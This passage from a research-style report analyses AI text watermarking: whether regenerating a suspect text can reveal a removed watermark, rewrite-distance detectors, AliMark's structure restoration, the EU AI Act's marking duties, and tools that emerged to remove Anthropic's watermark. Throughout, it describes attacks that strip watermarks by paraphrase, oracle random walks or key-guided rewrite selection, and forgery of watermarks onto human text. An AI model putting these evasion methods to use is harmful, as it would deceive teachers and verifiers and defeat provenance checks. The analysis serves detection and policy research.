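| 1.0 | 1 in 6,500 (0.954) | 1 in 640 (0.937) | 1 in 95,000 (0.888) |
| 1.2 | 1 in 140 million (0.946) | less than 1 in a billion billion (0.911) | less than 1 in a billion billion (0.836) |

At a temperature of 1.0, the median regenerated English passage scores below the usual green-list threshold of z = 4 (a false-positive rate of about 1 in 32,000). The detector would therefore miss at least half of these passages, even though they are two or three times as long as those in most watermark tests. Raising the temperature to 1.2 solves the problem for English and reduces similarity only slightly. Similarity falls more in the other languages, perhaps because the model was trained mostly on English. The similarity measure may also be less accurate outside English.

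These probabilities are more reliable than most. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each combination of watermark and tokenizer and kept the one whose scores on unmarked text best matched the theory. They then checked its false positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. This testing addresses the problem Dao and colleagues found with providers who draw a single key and never test it.

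Larger models preserved the meaning better but left weaker watermarks, because they concentrated probability on fewer candidates for each word. A provider could therefore regenerate suspect texts with a small model instead of its best one. Beam search, which explores several continuations at once and keeps the most promising ones, took more computing time but improved quality at a given watermark strength for most of the watermarks.

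When a small Llama model rewrote 4,000-token extracts from Dickens in one pass, it shortened them by 30%, and their similarity to the originals was 0.84. Rewriting them in 500-token chunks raised the similarity to 0.91 and produced a much stronger watermark. Both versions scored well above any usual detection threshold, so a single pass would have been good enough for detection alone.

Code is much harder to watermark. The eight-billion-parameter model rewrote short Python functions at a temperature of 1.0, and 92% of them still passed their tests. But the detector, with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, caught only 3% of these working functions. At a temperature of 1.4, it caught 29% of the working functions, while the share that worked fell to 71%. A provider does not need regenerated code to work, and at this temperature the detector caught 72% of the smallest model's rewrites, although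 only 16% of them worked. However, Fernandez and colleagues warn that broken code often repeats itself, which inflates the detection rate.

In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically for post-hoc watermarking. They use two paraphrasers, one for sentences that should carry a 0 and one for sentences that should carry a 1, and switch between them to encode a message. A third model learns to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. On texts of 128 tokens, the method caught 98% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. At the same rate, a green-list watermark in a paraphraser of the same size caught 26%, and Waterfall, an earlier scheme that changes how an ordinary Llama model samples its paraphrase, caught 62%. The comparison put Waterfall at a disadvantage because its designers used much stronger settings, which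 Xu and colleagues found spoiled the output of their small paraphraser.

The trained detector was less dependable at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it detected 78% of watermarked texts of the kind used in training. On other collections, the detection rate ranged from 2% to 92%. A provider that checks essays from every subject and type of school would need to know in advance which rate to expect.

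Together, these experiments make it likely that regeneration would put a detectable watermark into most prose of reasonable length, including text whose original watermark was removed. Regeneration also put one into Dickens's prose, so whether such a watermark shows who wrote the original is a separate question.

### Measuring how much the model changes the text

The verifier could instead compare the two versions. In *RAIDAR*, Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Refine this for me please" to have language models rewrite texts, then counted the characters that changed. The models changed human writing more than machine-written text. In one example, GPT-3.5 turned a customer's chatty, emphatic praise of a burger into a smooth, formal sentence, but changed little in a review written by a GPT model.

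Raidar uses this difference to classify texts. It improved on earlier detectors by up to 29 F1 points on news, student essays, code and three other kinds of writing. It does not need access to the model that wrote the text, because rewriting with one model can reveal text written by another. For the same reason, a small change suggests that a model wrote the text but does not identify which one.

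Desu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models are Self-Watermarked*, tried to identify the model. They have both the provider's model and a rival rewrite the suspect text x, and compute

r = D(G_c(x), x) / D(G_a(x), x)

where G_a(x) is the provider's rewrite, G_c(x) is the rival's, and D measures the distance between two texts. The provider claims the text if r is greater than 1 + δ, with δ usually set to 0.05. If the provider's model changes 20% of the text and the rival changes 25%, r is 1.25 and the provider claims it.

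They also propose strengthening the signal before release by having the model rewrite its own answer several times. Their argument uses a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. If each rewrite shrinks the distance between any two texts to at most L times what it was, where L is less than 1, then rewrite K + 1 changes the text at most L^K times as much as the first rewrite did. With L = 0.5, the sixth rewrite would change the text at most one thirty-second as much as the first. A language model is not guaranteed to behave this way, but in the experiments the changes shrank quickly and levelled off after about five to seven rounds.

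Desu and colleagues tested the method on 200 sentences that each model had translated from French into English. For two translation systems and GPT-3.5, precision (the share of claims that were correct) was at least 85% after a single rewrite. For a model from Cohere, it was 60% to 65% after one rewrite and 69% to 83% after five. Precision was also lower on paraphrasing and summarising, ranging from 67% to 92%. Single sentences give little to measure, so the method might work better on longer texts.

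A larger difficulty is that the ratio compares two models and leaves out human authors. If the provider's model changes text less than the rival model does, r can exceed the threshold on a text that a person wrote. A provider would have to test the method on a large amount of human writing before accusing anyone.

Rewriting by a different model also makes the source harder to identify. Desu and colleagues generated images with one version of Stable Diffusion, an image model, and had another version repaint them. The method could no longer tell which of the two had created the images, even when the original model had strengthened its fingerprint over five rounds. It could still rule out an uninvolved third model. An oracle attacker also uses one model to alter another's work, so an essay stripped of its watermark might match the attacker's editing model as strongly as the provider's. The method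 worked better on text with randomly substituted words, but such substitutions don't add a second model's style.

Raidar might survive the attack better, because the random walk replaces one model's words with another's and the finished essay is still entirely machine-written. But Harel-Canada and colleagues found that random word replacement also introduces grammatical errors. A rewriting model would correct those errors, and the extra changes would make the essay look more human. Mao and colleagues found that Raidar withstood prompts designed to make the original model write less detectable text, but that is a different test from editing the text afterwards.

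Detectors in general have difficulty with text that a model has rewritten. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for rerunning published detectors, compared four ways of producing machine text and found rewritten text the hardest to recognise, but results varied greatly with the detector and the type of writing. On rewritten stories, the detector ReMoDetect had an average AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

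*LLM Self-Recognition* describes another approach, which nudges a model's internal activations as it writes. This leaves a fingerprint that a detecting model can recover from its own activations, with a reported accuracy above 98%. But the provider has to add the fingerprint when it generates the text, so the method is closer to a new watermark than to a way of recognising text that has already lost one.

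The verifier could also regenerate the original instead of the suspect copy. In *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026), a verifier recreates an image from the settings its author used and compares the result with the suspect image. The test attack resynthesised each image with a diffusion model, which is what image researchers usually mean by "regeneration". None of the altered images escaped attribution, because the method compares whole images and has no hidden signal for an attacker to erase.

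A text provider could do something similar by keeping its answers, or the information needed to recreate them. Harel-Canada and colleagues' mixing tests are somewhat encouraging because one of their models could always trace an altered text to its source, but the models had only two sources to choose from. A provider would have to keep its users' private conversations and search billions of answers, many of them responses to the same school assignment.

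### Restoring the original sentence structure

Some watermarks survive a paraphrase but become hard to read because the sentences no longer line up. SemStamp checks each sentence against the previous one, so splitting a sentence in two also disrupts the check on the next sentence. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that it changed the number of sentences in most of them. On text from BookSum, a collection of literary works, such paraphrases cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22% at a false positive rate of 5%.

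AliMark avoids depending on the previous sentence by using a long secret string of bits. Each sentence is meant to carry the next eight bits. To read them, the software checks which side of each of eight secret directions the sentence's embedding lies on, with one side standing for 0 and the other for 1. The model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software keeps one that matches the most bits. If each candidate's bits were independent coin tosses, at least one of the 64 would match all eight bits about 22% of the time, and at least seven about 90% of the time.

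To check a text, the software first tries to undo the paraphraser's changes to its structure:

1. It makes one new version for each pair of neighbouring sentences, with the two merged, and one for each sentence, with that sentence cut at its midpoint. A ten-sentence text yields 19 new versions, plus the original.
2. It reads the bits from each version and aligns them with opening stretches of the secret string of various lengths. Adding or removing a sentence costs eight points, and matching two sentences costs one point for each bit that differs.
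3. It converts each alignment cost into a z-score, based on the cost of aligning random bits, and keeps the highest score.

Taking the best of so many attempts also raises the scores of human writing, so the threshold has to be set using human texts that have gone through the same steps. The table gives detection rates for text from OPT-1.3B at a false positive rate of 5%. C4 is a collection of web pages.

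| Watermark | BookSum, DIPPER | BookSum, GPT-3.5 | C4, DIPPER | C4, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliMark | 61.6% | 66.6% | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| PMark | 30.4% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| SemStamp | 26.7% | 22.0% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SynthID-Text | 1.8% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Green list | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

AliMark's lead over the other sentence-level watermarks is large, but its lead over the green list is probably exaggerated. Huo and colleagues detected far more paraphrased green-list texts, even at a stricter false positive rate.

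Li and colleagues also switched off parts of the detector to see how much each contributed. Against DIPPER and GPT-3.5, removing the merging and splitting step usually weakened detection more than removing the flexible alignment. The step added only 0.27 seconds to the check of a 128-sentence text, raising the time from 0.07 to 0.34 seconds. Its main limitation is that each version undoes only one merge or split, while a thorough paraphrase may contain many. Li and colleagues suggest training a model to decide which sentences to rejoin or divide.

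The tests of AliMark covered paraphrasers and the insertion, deletion and reordering of sentences. Its performance against the oracle attack would depend on how the attacker edits. The most successful version of the random walk rewrote one sentence at a time, which should leave the structure mostly intact and give AliMark little to restore. The watermark would then have to survive in the meaning of the sentences. After two paraphrasers that also worked sentence by sentence, AliMark still caught about 96% of the BookSum texts and 81% to 91% of the C4 texts. But these paraphrasers went through each text once, whereas a long walk may rewrite the same sentence several times and move its meaning a little further each time.

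Restoration adds no watermark, so apart from false positives, the detector can find only a watermark that was already there. This makes a positive result much easier to interpret than one from regenerated text. But restoration cannot recover a watermark that the attacker has completely destroyed. The restoring software is also part of the detector, so Zhang and colleagues' theorem still applies if the combined system has a low false positive rate.

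A provider may not need restoration if it chooses SAMark or one of the designs in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*. Simpler repairs are possible, such as correcting the spelling before detection, but *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025) argues that an attacker who knows any fixed clean-up step can find changes that get past it.

### Marking text again while its origin is known

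A provider knows when its own model has just written a text. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023) applies this to companies that buy text from another firm's model and cannot change how the model samples its words. When the text arrives, the company's software watermarks it by generating synonyms that fit the context and choosing among them with a secret rule. The paper's abstract carries such a watermark, which the paper's detector recognises at a 99% significance level.

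A user can get a similar result without any special procedure by pasting an old answer into a watermarking chatbot and asking for a revision. The model writes the new version with a fresh watermark, even if the old one had weakened. A provider could also use Fernandez and colleagues' method to mark stored text that its model wrote before the watermark was introduced, but copies that users had already taken would remain unmarked.

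Adding a second watermark usually damages the first, because inserting it involves paraphrasing the text. Xu and colleagues measured how well post-hoc watermarks survived another rewrite. That rewrite added no watermark, so their figures, all for a false positive rate of 1%, are only a guide to what a second watermark would do.

| Watermark | Before the second rewrite | After translation into Spanish and back | After paraphrase by Llama-2-7B |
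|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98.0% | 67.4% | 43.9% |
| Waterfall | 62.4% | 11.8% | 3.1% |
| KTH, which uses the key to choose tokens | 61.4% | 30.6% | 32.0% |
| Green list | 25.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Xu and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a paraphrase could happen to restore the exact text from before watermarking. No detector could then find the watermark. *REMARK-LLM* (2023) treats adding a second watermark as a removal attack, alongside deleting words and rephrasing.

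Regenerating a suspect text may remove almost all of the original watermark, which could have been the best evidence available. A careful verifier would therefore run the detector on the text as received and keep a copy before regenerating it.

*WaterVIB* (2026), a watermark for images, handles overlaid marks by not adding a new one when its decoder already detects one. A text provider could adopt the same rule, but its key detects only its own watermark, so it would need access to another company's detector to avoid overwriting that company's mark. The rule also offers no protection once an attacker has removed the first watermark, because the software then detects no mark and adds a new one.

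Marking text again can keep its watermark strong as long as the text keeps passing through the provider's systems. But an oracle attacker works outside those systems, so the provider cannot mark the text again during the attack. Adding a fresh watermark just beforehand would only mean that the attacker started with a more strongly marked text and needed more steps to erase the watermark.

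## What a watermark found after regeneration proves

A detector can easily find a watermark in human writing, such as Charles Dickens's novels, once a watermarking model has rewritten it. Fernandez and colleagues rewrote 500-token extracts from Dickens with a small Llama model. Unmarked text would match the rewritten extracts' average score about once in 20 billion billion attempts. If a teacher had submitted these extracts as suspect essays, the provider would have reported a very strong match.

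The detector would have been right, because the rewritten extracts do carry the watermark. Its false positive rate applies only to texts without the watermark, and after regeneration almost every text has it. The error is to conclude from a watermark in the regenerated text that the submitted text had one too.

### A test that flags everyone

Francati and colleagues include soundness in their definition of a watermark, meaning that the detector should almost never flag text that a person or an unrelated model wrote. Regeneration followed by detection, treated as one test, doesn't meet this requirement. It escapes the impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues only because it flags so much human writing. The theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of about half of 1 minus the false positive rate, so if the combined test flags 98% of human writing, the guaranteed rate falls to about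 1%.

In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 500 essays written by people and 500 written by its model and then stripped of their watermark by an attacker. After regeneration, the detector flags 98% of both groups. Before regeneration, it flags only 10% of the stripped essays and 1% of the human ones.

| Test | Stripped essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that a model wrote |
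|---|---|---|---|
| Detector after regeneration | 490 | 490 | 50% |
| Detector on the submitted essay | 50 | 5 | 91% |

Before either test, the odds that a given essay came from the model were even. They stay even after the regeneration test, whether or not it flags the essay, because it flags all but ten essays of each kind. A flag from the direct test raises the odds to ten to one. Only the direct test gives the teacher a reason to suspect one essay more than another, although it misses 450 stripped essays.

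Stripped essays are probably much rarer than this in a real class. If they make up 5% of submissions, a flag from the direct test raises the probability that a model wrote the essay from 5% to about 34%. That is too low for an accusation but enough to justify a conversation with the student. A flag after regeneration leaves the probability at 5%.

The two rates after regeneration might differ slightly in practice. A model may be more certain of its next word when it rewrites predictable machine prose, which would weaken the watermark. Human essays would then get stronger watermarks, and a high score would suggest that a human wrote the original. No published test appears to have measured this.

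### Why rewriting cannot add evidence

A more general argument does not need the illustration's assumption of equal rates. The provider's software produces the new version from the submitted text, the key and fresh random numbers, so who wrote the submitted text can affect the new version only through the text itself.

Fix the key, and let q(x) be the probability that the detector flags text x after regeneration. This probability is the same whether a person or a model wrote x. The overall rate at which the procedure flags texts of a given origin is therefore

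Pr[flag | origin] = Σ Pr[x | origin] × q(x)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Now imagine a verifier who never looks at a regenerated version and simply flags each submitted text x with probability q(x). This verifier has exactly the same detection rate and the same false positive rate. Every test on regenerated text thus has an equally good counterpart on the submitted text, so the best test on the submitted text is at least as good as any test on the new version.

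This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If O is the origin, X the submitted text, Y the regenerated text and K the key, it states that

I(O; Y | K) ≤ I(O; X | K)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity gives about another. If an essay's two possible origins are equally likely, learning which one is correct gives one bit of information. The direct test in the illustration gives about 0.03 bits about the origin, and the test after regeneration gives none.

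The argument still holds if the verifier rewrites the text many times, compares the old and new versions, or uses a very capable model, because a test on the submitted text could use the same model. The argument does not cover evidence from outside the text. A provider that finds a close match among its stored answers, or a teacher who sees earlier drafts after asking for them, has learned something new.

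Rewriting can also destroy much of the original watermark. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to restore natural sentence structure to texts carrying their AliMark watermark, without changing the meaning, before running the detector. Detection on unattacked texts fell from 100% to 77.4% for literary passages and from 99.4% to 59.2% for web pages.

### How restoring the structure can still help

The inequality concerns the best possible tests, and real detectors fall short of them. For a fixed false positive rate, the best test compares the probability of the submitted text if it were a stripped text with its probability if a person had written it. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for whole essays. A green-list detector only counts green tokens and uses nothing else in the text that might indicate its origin.

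Rearranging a text can therefore help a detector use evidence that is already there but would otherwise be missed. AliMark's software does this when it rejoins a sentence that a paraphraser has split, which corrects how the sentences are grouped for detection. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) instead combines a watermark detector with detectors based on other signs of machine writing.

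Keeping the highest of many scores also raises the scores of human writing, and the effect can be large. For a text of 12 sentences, AliMark's software examines 24 versions. It compares each version with stretches of the secret string that are half to one and a half times as long, which gives about 313 scores. The table shows how large the effect would be if these scores were independent and normally distributed. It also includes the 144 versions that Li and colleagues obtained by allowing one merge and one split in the same version.

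| Scores tried | Chance of flagging human text if each score has a 1% chance | z-score threshold that keeps the overall chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 |
| 24 | 21% | 3.34 |
| 144 | 76% | 3.81 |
| 313 | 96% | 4.00 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of scores. It works whether or not the scores are independent, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for each score. But AliMark's versions share most of their sentences, so their scores are correlated and the correction is stricter than necessary. It is better to run the complete procedure on several thousand human texts, record the highest score for each and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of those scores exceed.

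Whichever method the provider uses, restoration helps only if it raises the scores of marked texts by more than it raises the threshold. In the 144-version test, the extra versions instead reduced detection of web text after a GPT-3.5 paraphrase from 51.6% to 43.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that they had inflated the scores of human writing. A verifier who consults several providers' detectors, or who regenerates a text repeatedly and reports only the best result, also needs a higher threshold.

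### What the size of the change reveals

The data-processing argument also applies to a verifier who has a model rewrite the suspect text and measures how much it changes, but the consequences are milder. The size of the change is a property of the submitted text, so measuring it can't add information to what the text already contains, though it can extract information that a watermark detector ignores.

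*Learn-to-Distance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why this works. It treats texts as points in a space, where the texts a model tends to write occupy a smaller region. It assumes that rewriting moves a text to the nearest point in that region and then shifts it slightly. Human writing usually starts outside the region, so it moves further than machine text, which is already inside. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that rewriting changes human writing at least as much as machine text on average, with equality only if all human writing lies within the region.

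A difference between averages may still be of little use when the false positive rate has to be low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model changes 40% of a human text on average and 30% of a machine text, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points for each and normal distributions. To flag only 1% of human texts, the verifier must set the threshold at

0.40 − 2.33 × 0.08 ≈ 0.214

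Only about 14% of machine texts change by less than this. Among the 1,000 essays in the earlier example, the test would flag 70 of the 500 machine texts and five human ones. That is slightly better than the direct watermark test, but it still misses 430 machine texts.

The same distributions give an AUROC of 0.81, which looks much better than a detection rate of 14%. Zhou and colleagues report only AUROC, so the detection rate at a strict threshold has to be estimated. On GPT-3.5 Turbo text from 21 fields, Raidar, the rewriting test of Mao and colleagues, averaged an AUROC of 0.745. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which trains a language model to measure the distance between a text and its rewrite, averaged 0.948. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these averages would correspond to detection rates of about 8% and 49% at a false positive rate of 1%. The estimate for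 the newer method ranges from about 16% on medical text to 92% on creative writing. Real scores may not fit this assumption at the extremes, where a strict threshold lies.

*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) identifies which model wrote a text by having several models rewrite it and choosing the one that changes it least. If every model changes the text by more than a threshold, the method classifies it as human. The threshold is the median of the largest changes in the training examples, so it does not hold the false positive rate at a chosen level such as 1%.

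Desu and colleagues also try to identify the source. For one translation system, what they call precision fell from 94% to 88% when they made the threshold for a claim stricter. A stricter threshold normally raises precision by removing wrong claims, so their figure seems to reflect how many of the system's own sentences passed the test. It can't serve as a false positive rate on human writing.

### Where the oracle attack would move a text

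How well a rewriting test works on stripped text depends on where the attack moves the text on this scale. The table continues the example, with the human average at 40%, the standard deviation at 8 points and the threshold unchanged.

| Average change in stripped texts | Stripped texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 35% | 4% |
| 40% | 1% |

The attack could move the text in either direction. Errors it introduces would move the text towards the human average, because the provider's model would correct them. But the quality oracle rejects many of those errors and may more often accept the smooth, conventional prose that language models tend to leave unchanged. After hundreds of these decisions, the text could be closer to typical machine writing than it was at the start.

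The nearest evidence comes from two simpler attacks that Zhou and colleagues tested. One reworded the machine text with a paraphraser based on T5, the model family that filled the gaps in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The other swapped two neighbouring words in each long sentence. Raidar's AUROC dropped substantially under these attacks. The newer method's AUROC held steady or improved on news and declined slightly on stories and encyclopedic answers. Neither attack used a quality oracle or a long chain of edits, so the average and the spread for text after the full oracle attack remain unmeasured.

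An attacker could also adapt by running a rewriting test and discarding versions that look too much like machine writing. Unlike watermark detection, this test needs no secret key, so anyone with an open model can run it. If the random walk did mix, a test might still show that a machine had produced the text, but nothing in the text would point to the provider. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that real walks stop well short of mixing, so some traces of the original probably remain.

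### Marking text whose origin is already known

The objection does not apply when a provider marks its own model's answer again before releasing it. The provider knows from its own records that the model wrote the answer, and the watermark records this in the text. The provider never marks human writing at that stage, so finding the watermark later is evidence that the text came from the model. Desu and colleagues' proposal that a model should rewrite its answers several times before release has the same advantage.

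This protection doesn't cover text that an oracle attacker edits outside the provider's systems. If someone later pastes the edited copy into the provider's chatbot, the provider can tell where it came from only by matching it to a stored answer. Marking the copy again would treat it the same way as an essay written by a human.

The attacker can also strip the text again whenever the provider releases a freshly marked version. *OpenMarkX* (2025) had a Qwen model paraphrase 200-token passages. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, one paraphrase reduced detection to 32% for the paper's own watermark and 25% for a green-list watermark. After three consecutive paraphrases, the rates were 17% and 12%. When the attacker also had the detector or its key and could choose the lowest-scoring of eight rewrites, the rates were 3% and 0%.

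Nobody renewed the watermark between these rounds. If a provider did, the score would recover until the next paraphrase, and each side would need one more rewrite per round. The attacker would still have the advantage, because the person who submits a text decides who edits it last. In a private check, the provider makes the last change, so the attacker cannot remove the watermark from the regenerated copy, but doesn't need to, because a watermark in that copy is not evidence about the original.

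### Written by a model or processed by one

Even an ordinary watermark, found in a text exactly as submitted, may be weak evidence of authorship. According to Anthropic, its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude is fully marked because Claude chose every word, although the ideas may all be the original author's. If Claude only proofreads a text lightly, most of the words are still the person's, and there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected.

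Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* therefore describes a detected mark as a sign that Claude may have processed the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), reporting on the scheme's announcement, noted that human writing may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. The risk depends on how the software changes the text. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that restructuring an essay can produce new text for the watermark to attach to, while changing only its headings or file type may not. It also warns that professors, employers and courts may act on a detection result without having read these qualifications.

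Regeneration turns this occasional problem into a certainty, because the provider's model processes every essay that the provider checks. The regenerated copy carries the provider's genuine watermark. If that copy leaves the check, for example in an email to the student or in a school's records, a later verifier who does not know its history could take the watermark as proof that the student cheated. The provider would have to delete these copies or label them clearly.

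Someone could also easily create such a copy on purpose. United Nations University cites research from ETH Zurich in which attackers forged a watermark on human text more than 80% of the time, for less than $50 in queries. An attacker who wants another person's essay to test positive, and does not mind changing its wording, could ask the watermarking model to paraphrase it.

A watermark doesn't guarantee the content of a text either. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 change a few words in watermarked passages to make them inaccurate or reverse their meaning. About 94% of the altered passages still scored above the usual detection threshold of 4. Of 100 altered passages checked by hand, 92 were fluent and contradicted or misstated the original. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark cannot prove authenticity on its own, and suggest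 adding a digital signature that any edit to the text would invalidate. Regeneration would make this problem worse, because the provider's model would rewrite and watermark the false statement along with the text around it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test all of this on one collection of texts. They would apply the oracle attack to essays from a watermarking model, then compare the detector's results on the submitted texts before and after regeneration. They would also measure how much the model changes each text and try restoring its sentence structure. The human writing should match the machine writing in subject and length, and the collection should include the mixed cases that a school would meet.

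| Texts | What they would measure |
|---|---|
| Human writing | False positives |
| Human writing after the same attack | Whether the attack itself triggers the test |
| Human writing that the model proofread or translated | Whether the test can tell processing from authorship |
| The model's text, unaltered | Detection before any attack |
| The model's text, stripped | Detection after the oracle attack |
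| The model's text, revised by people | Detection after ordinary editing |
| Another model's text, stripped | Whether the test identifies the provider |

The attacked human writing is an essential control. When te Lintelo and colleagues tested their watermark for stolen models, they included a similar control. A paraphraser that added no watermark rewrote both marked and innocent texts, and the detector flagged at most 1.1% of the innocent ones. A provider that regenerates with its own watermarking model should have to report what share of innocent texts its detector flags after regeneration.

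The researchers should report the mixed texts separately, because an essay that a person wrote and a model translated has no single correct answer. Mixed texts are also likely to be the hardest cases. In the human-revision task of *OpenTuringBench* (2025), where texts combine human and machine work, no detector that had to name the model scored above 0.3 on F1.

The researchers would have to fix every threshold in advance, using a separate set of human texts that had gone through the same steps. They should aim for a false positive rate of 1% and repeat the test with several keys. With 4,000 human texts in the final test, they could measure a false positive rate near 1% to within about 0.3 percentage points, and with 1,000 stripped texts, a detection rate near 10% to within about 2 points.

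Regeneration could flag almost every text at the detector's ordinary threshold without contradicting the data-processing argument. Once the researchers raise the threshold so that only 1% of regenerated human essays exceed it, the test should catch few stripped texts, and no more than the best direct test could. If regeneration still caught clearly more of them than the existing detector did on the submitted texts, it would have revealed evidence that the existing detector misses. Researchers could then look for that evidence in the submitted text and build a detector that tests for it directly.

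## The case that a watermark need only catch low-effort use

Regeneration cannot recover a watermark that an attacker has removed, so providers have to decide whether a removable one is worth having. Zhang and colleagues have a theorem which implies that attackers can remove any watermark under certain assumptions. They still accept that weak watermarks are useful, for example for keeping machine-written text out of the training data for new models.

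Filtering training data is a favourable case because few people have a reason to strip the watermark from a text before a developer collects it. Errors also do little harm, since a missed page makes the data slightly less clean and a false positive removes one page among billions. The main difficulty is coverage, because each company's key can detect only that company's watermark.

For essays and news stories, the argument is that a watermark is useful even if it catches only people who don't try to remove it. The detector can catch a student who pastes a chatbot's answer straight into an essay. A student who removes the watermark first will probably escape, but would also have escaped if there were no watermark.

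### What a clean result is worth

The main objection is that a removable watermark misleads people who rely on it, because they may take a clean result as proof that a person wrote the text. To illustrate how serious this is with invented numbers, suppose a model wrote 200 of 1,000 essays. The detector catches 80% of the machine-written essays that were left unaltered. It also flags 1% of the human essays and 1% of the machine-written ones whose watermark was removed.

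| Share of machine-written essays that students strip | Flagged essays that a model wrote | Unflagged essays that a model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| Half | 91% | 13% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

When half the cheating students remove the watermark from their essays, a flag is almost as strong evidence of cheating as before, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of innocence. The watermark therefore mainly misleads people who use it to clear others of suspicion. Anthropic warns against this use because text from Claude may carry no detectable mark for several reasons, including heavy editing, paraphrase, translation, mixing with other writing and short length. Six older models may also fail to mark text reliably when a developer changes certain default settings.

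In its August announcement, Anthropic said that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that replacing every word will, and that one could then question whether the text was still AI-generated. That is a fair reply when a person does the rewriting, but not when another model does it in seconds, because the text is still entirely machine-written.

The low-effort case therefore depends on how many people will take one extra step to remove the watermark. No one appears to have published a measurement of this, and the number could change as removal tools become easier to use.

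### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text even if attackers can remove the mark. Article 50(2), given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, says that a system's outputs must carry a machine-readable mark and be detectable as generated or altered by AI. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied are exempt.

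The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), whose drafting was led by independent experts, gives the details. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, and providers that don't sign must show another way that they comply. The code generally requires two marks, a watermark and digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file alongside its content), but a watermark alone is enough for plain text, which has nowhere to store metadata. Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens,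 even though the result may be less reliable than in very long text. The drafters expect this minimum length to fall as methods improve.

The robustness requirement is demanding as written. Signatories must make their marks withstand ordinary processing, including word swaps, paraphrasing, and translation to another language and back. They must also assess deliberate attacks, including removal. Under the code, robustness is judged across all of a provider's marks together, so an image's metadata and watermark can make up for each other's weaknesses, but plain text has no second mark to make up for a weak watermark.

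Anthropic has signed the code while acknowledging that paraphrase and translation may defeat its watermark. These positions are compatible only because the code, like the law, requires no more than is technically feasible. Neither sets a minimum detection rate after a paraphrase. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) had already objected in March that the law's four criteria lacked operational definitions. The final code, published in June, still leaves providers to rely on their own tests until common benchmarks exist. A regulator might one day argue that designs such as k-SwordStamp have raised the state of the art, but a provider could reply that drafting more than a hundred candidates for each sentence costs too much.

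To deal with text whose watermark has been removed, signatories may offer forensic detection, which looks for other signs of machine writing. But Bontcheva and colleagues judged these methods too immature to meet the law's requirements, and they allow providers to restrict the results to verified experts.

### Who can use the detectors

Signatories must offer a free detector, normally to everyone who might encounter the content. For watermarks in plain text, they may restrict access to verified experts because the results can be misleading or uncertain. These experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. The restriction should end once more reliable detectors become standard.

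Anthropic has used this exception. By early December 2026 it had opened its promised detection interface, but only as a private preview. Eligible organisations of the kinds named in the code can apply, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Anyone can use a separate free tool to check the signed metadata in a file, but the public cannot test a passage of text for the watermark. Anthropic lists 19 models that apply the watermark in its own products, and it does so worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region.

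A university might therefore be able to test an essay when the student who submitted it cannot. The code gives the student some protection by requiring the provider to supply, on request, a digitally signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash of the text. The student could then confirm which version the university had tested and that nobody had altered the result. But a signed result can still be a false positive, and only someone with access to the detector could investigate by testing the student's earlier work.

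### The removal tools of August 2026

Anthropic announced the watermark in a help article on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Three days later, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described a rush of tools that claimed to remove it. Most of them deleted metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so these deletions leave it intact. Guillaume Meyer, who developed the most popular tool, acknowledged that the part meant to rewrite the text did not work yet.

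*Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 19 August the tool did rewrite text, though without any guarantee that the watermark would be gone. It had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects that interest them. US searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen by 60% in a week. These figures show curiosity about removal but don't measure how many people removed a watermark.

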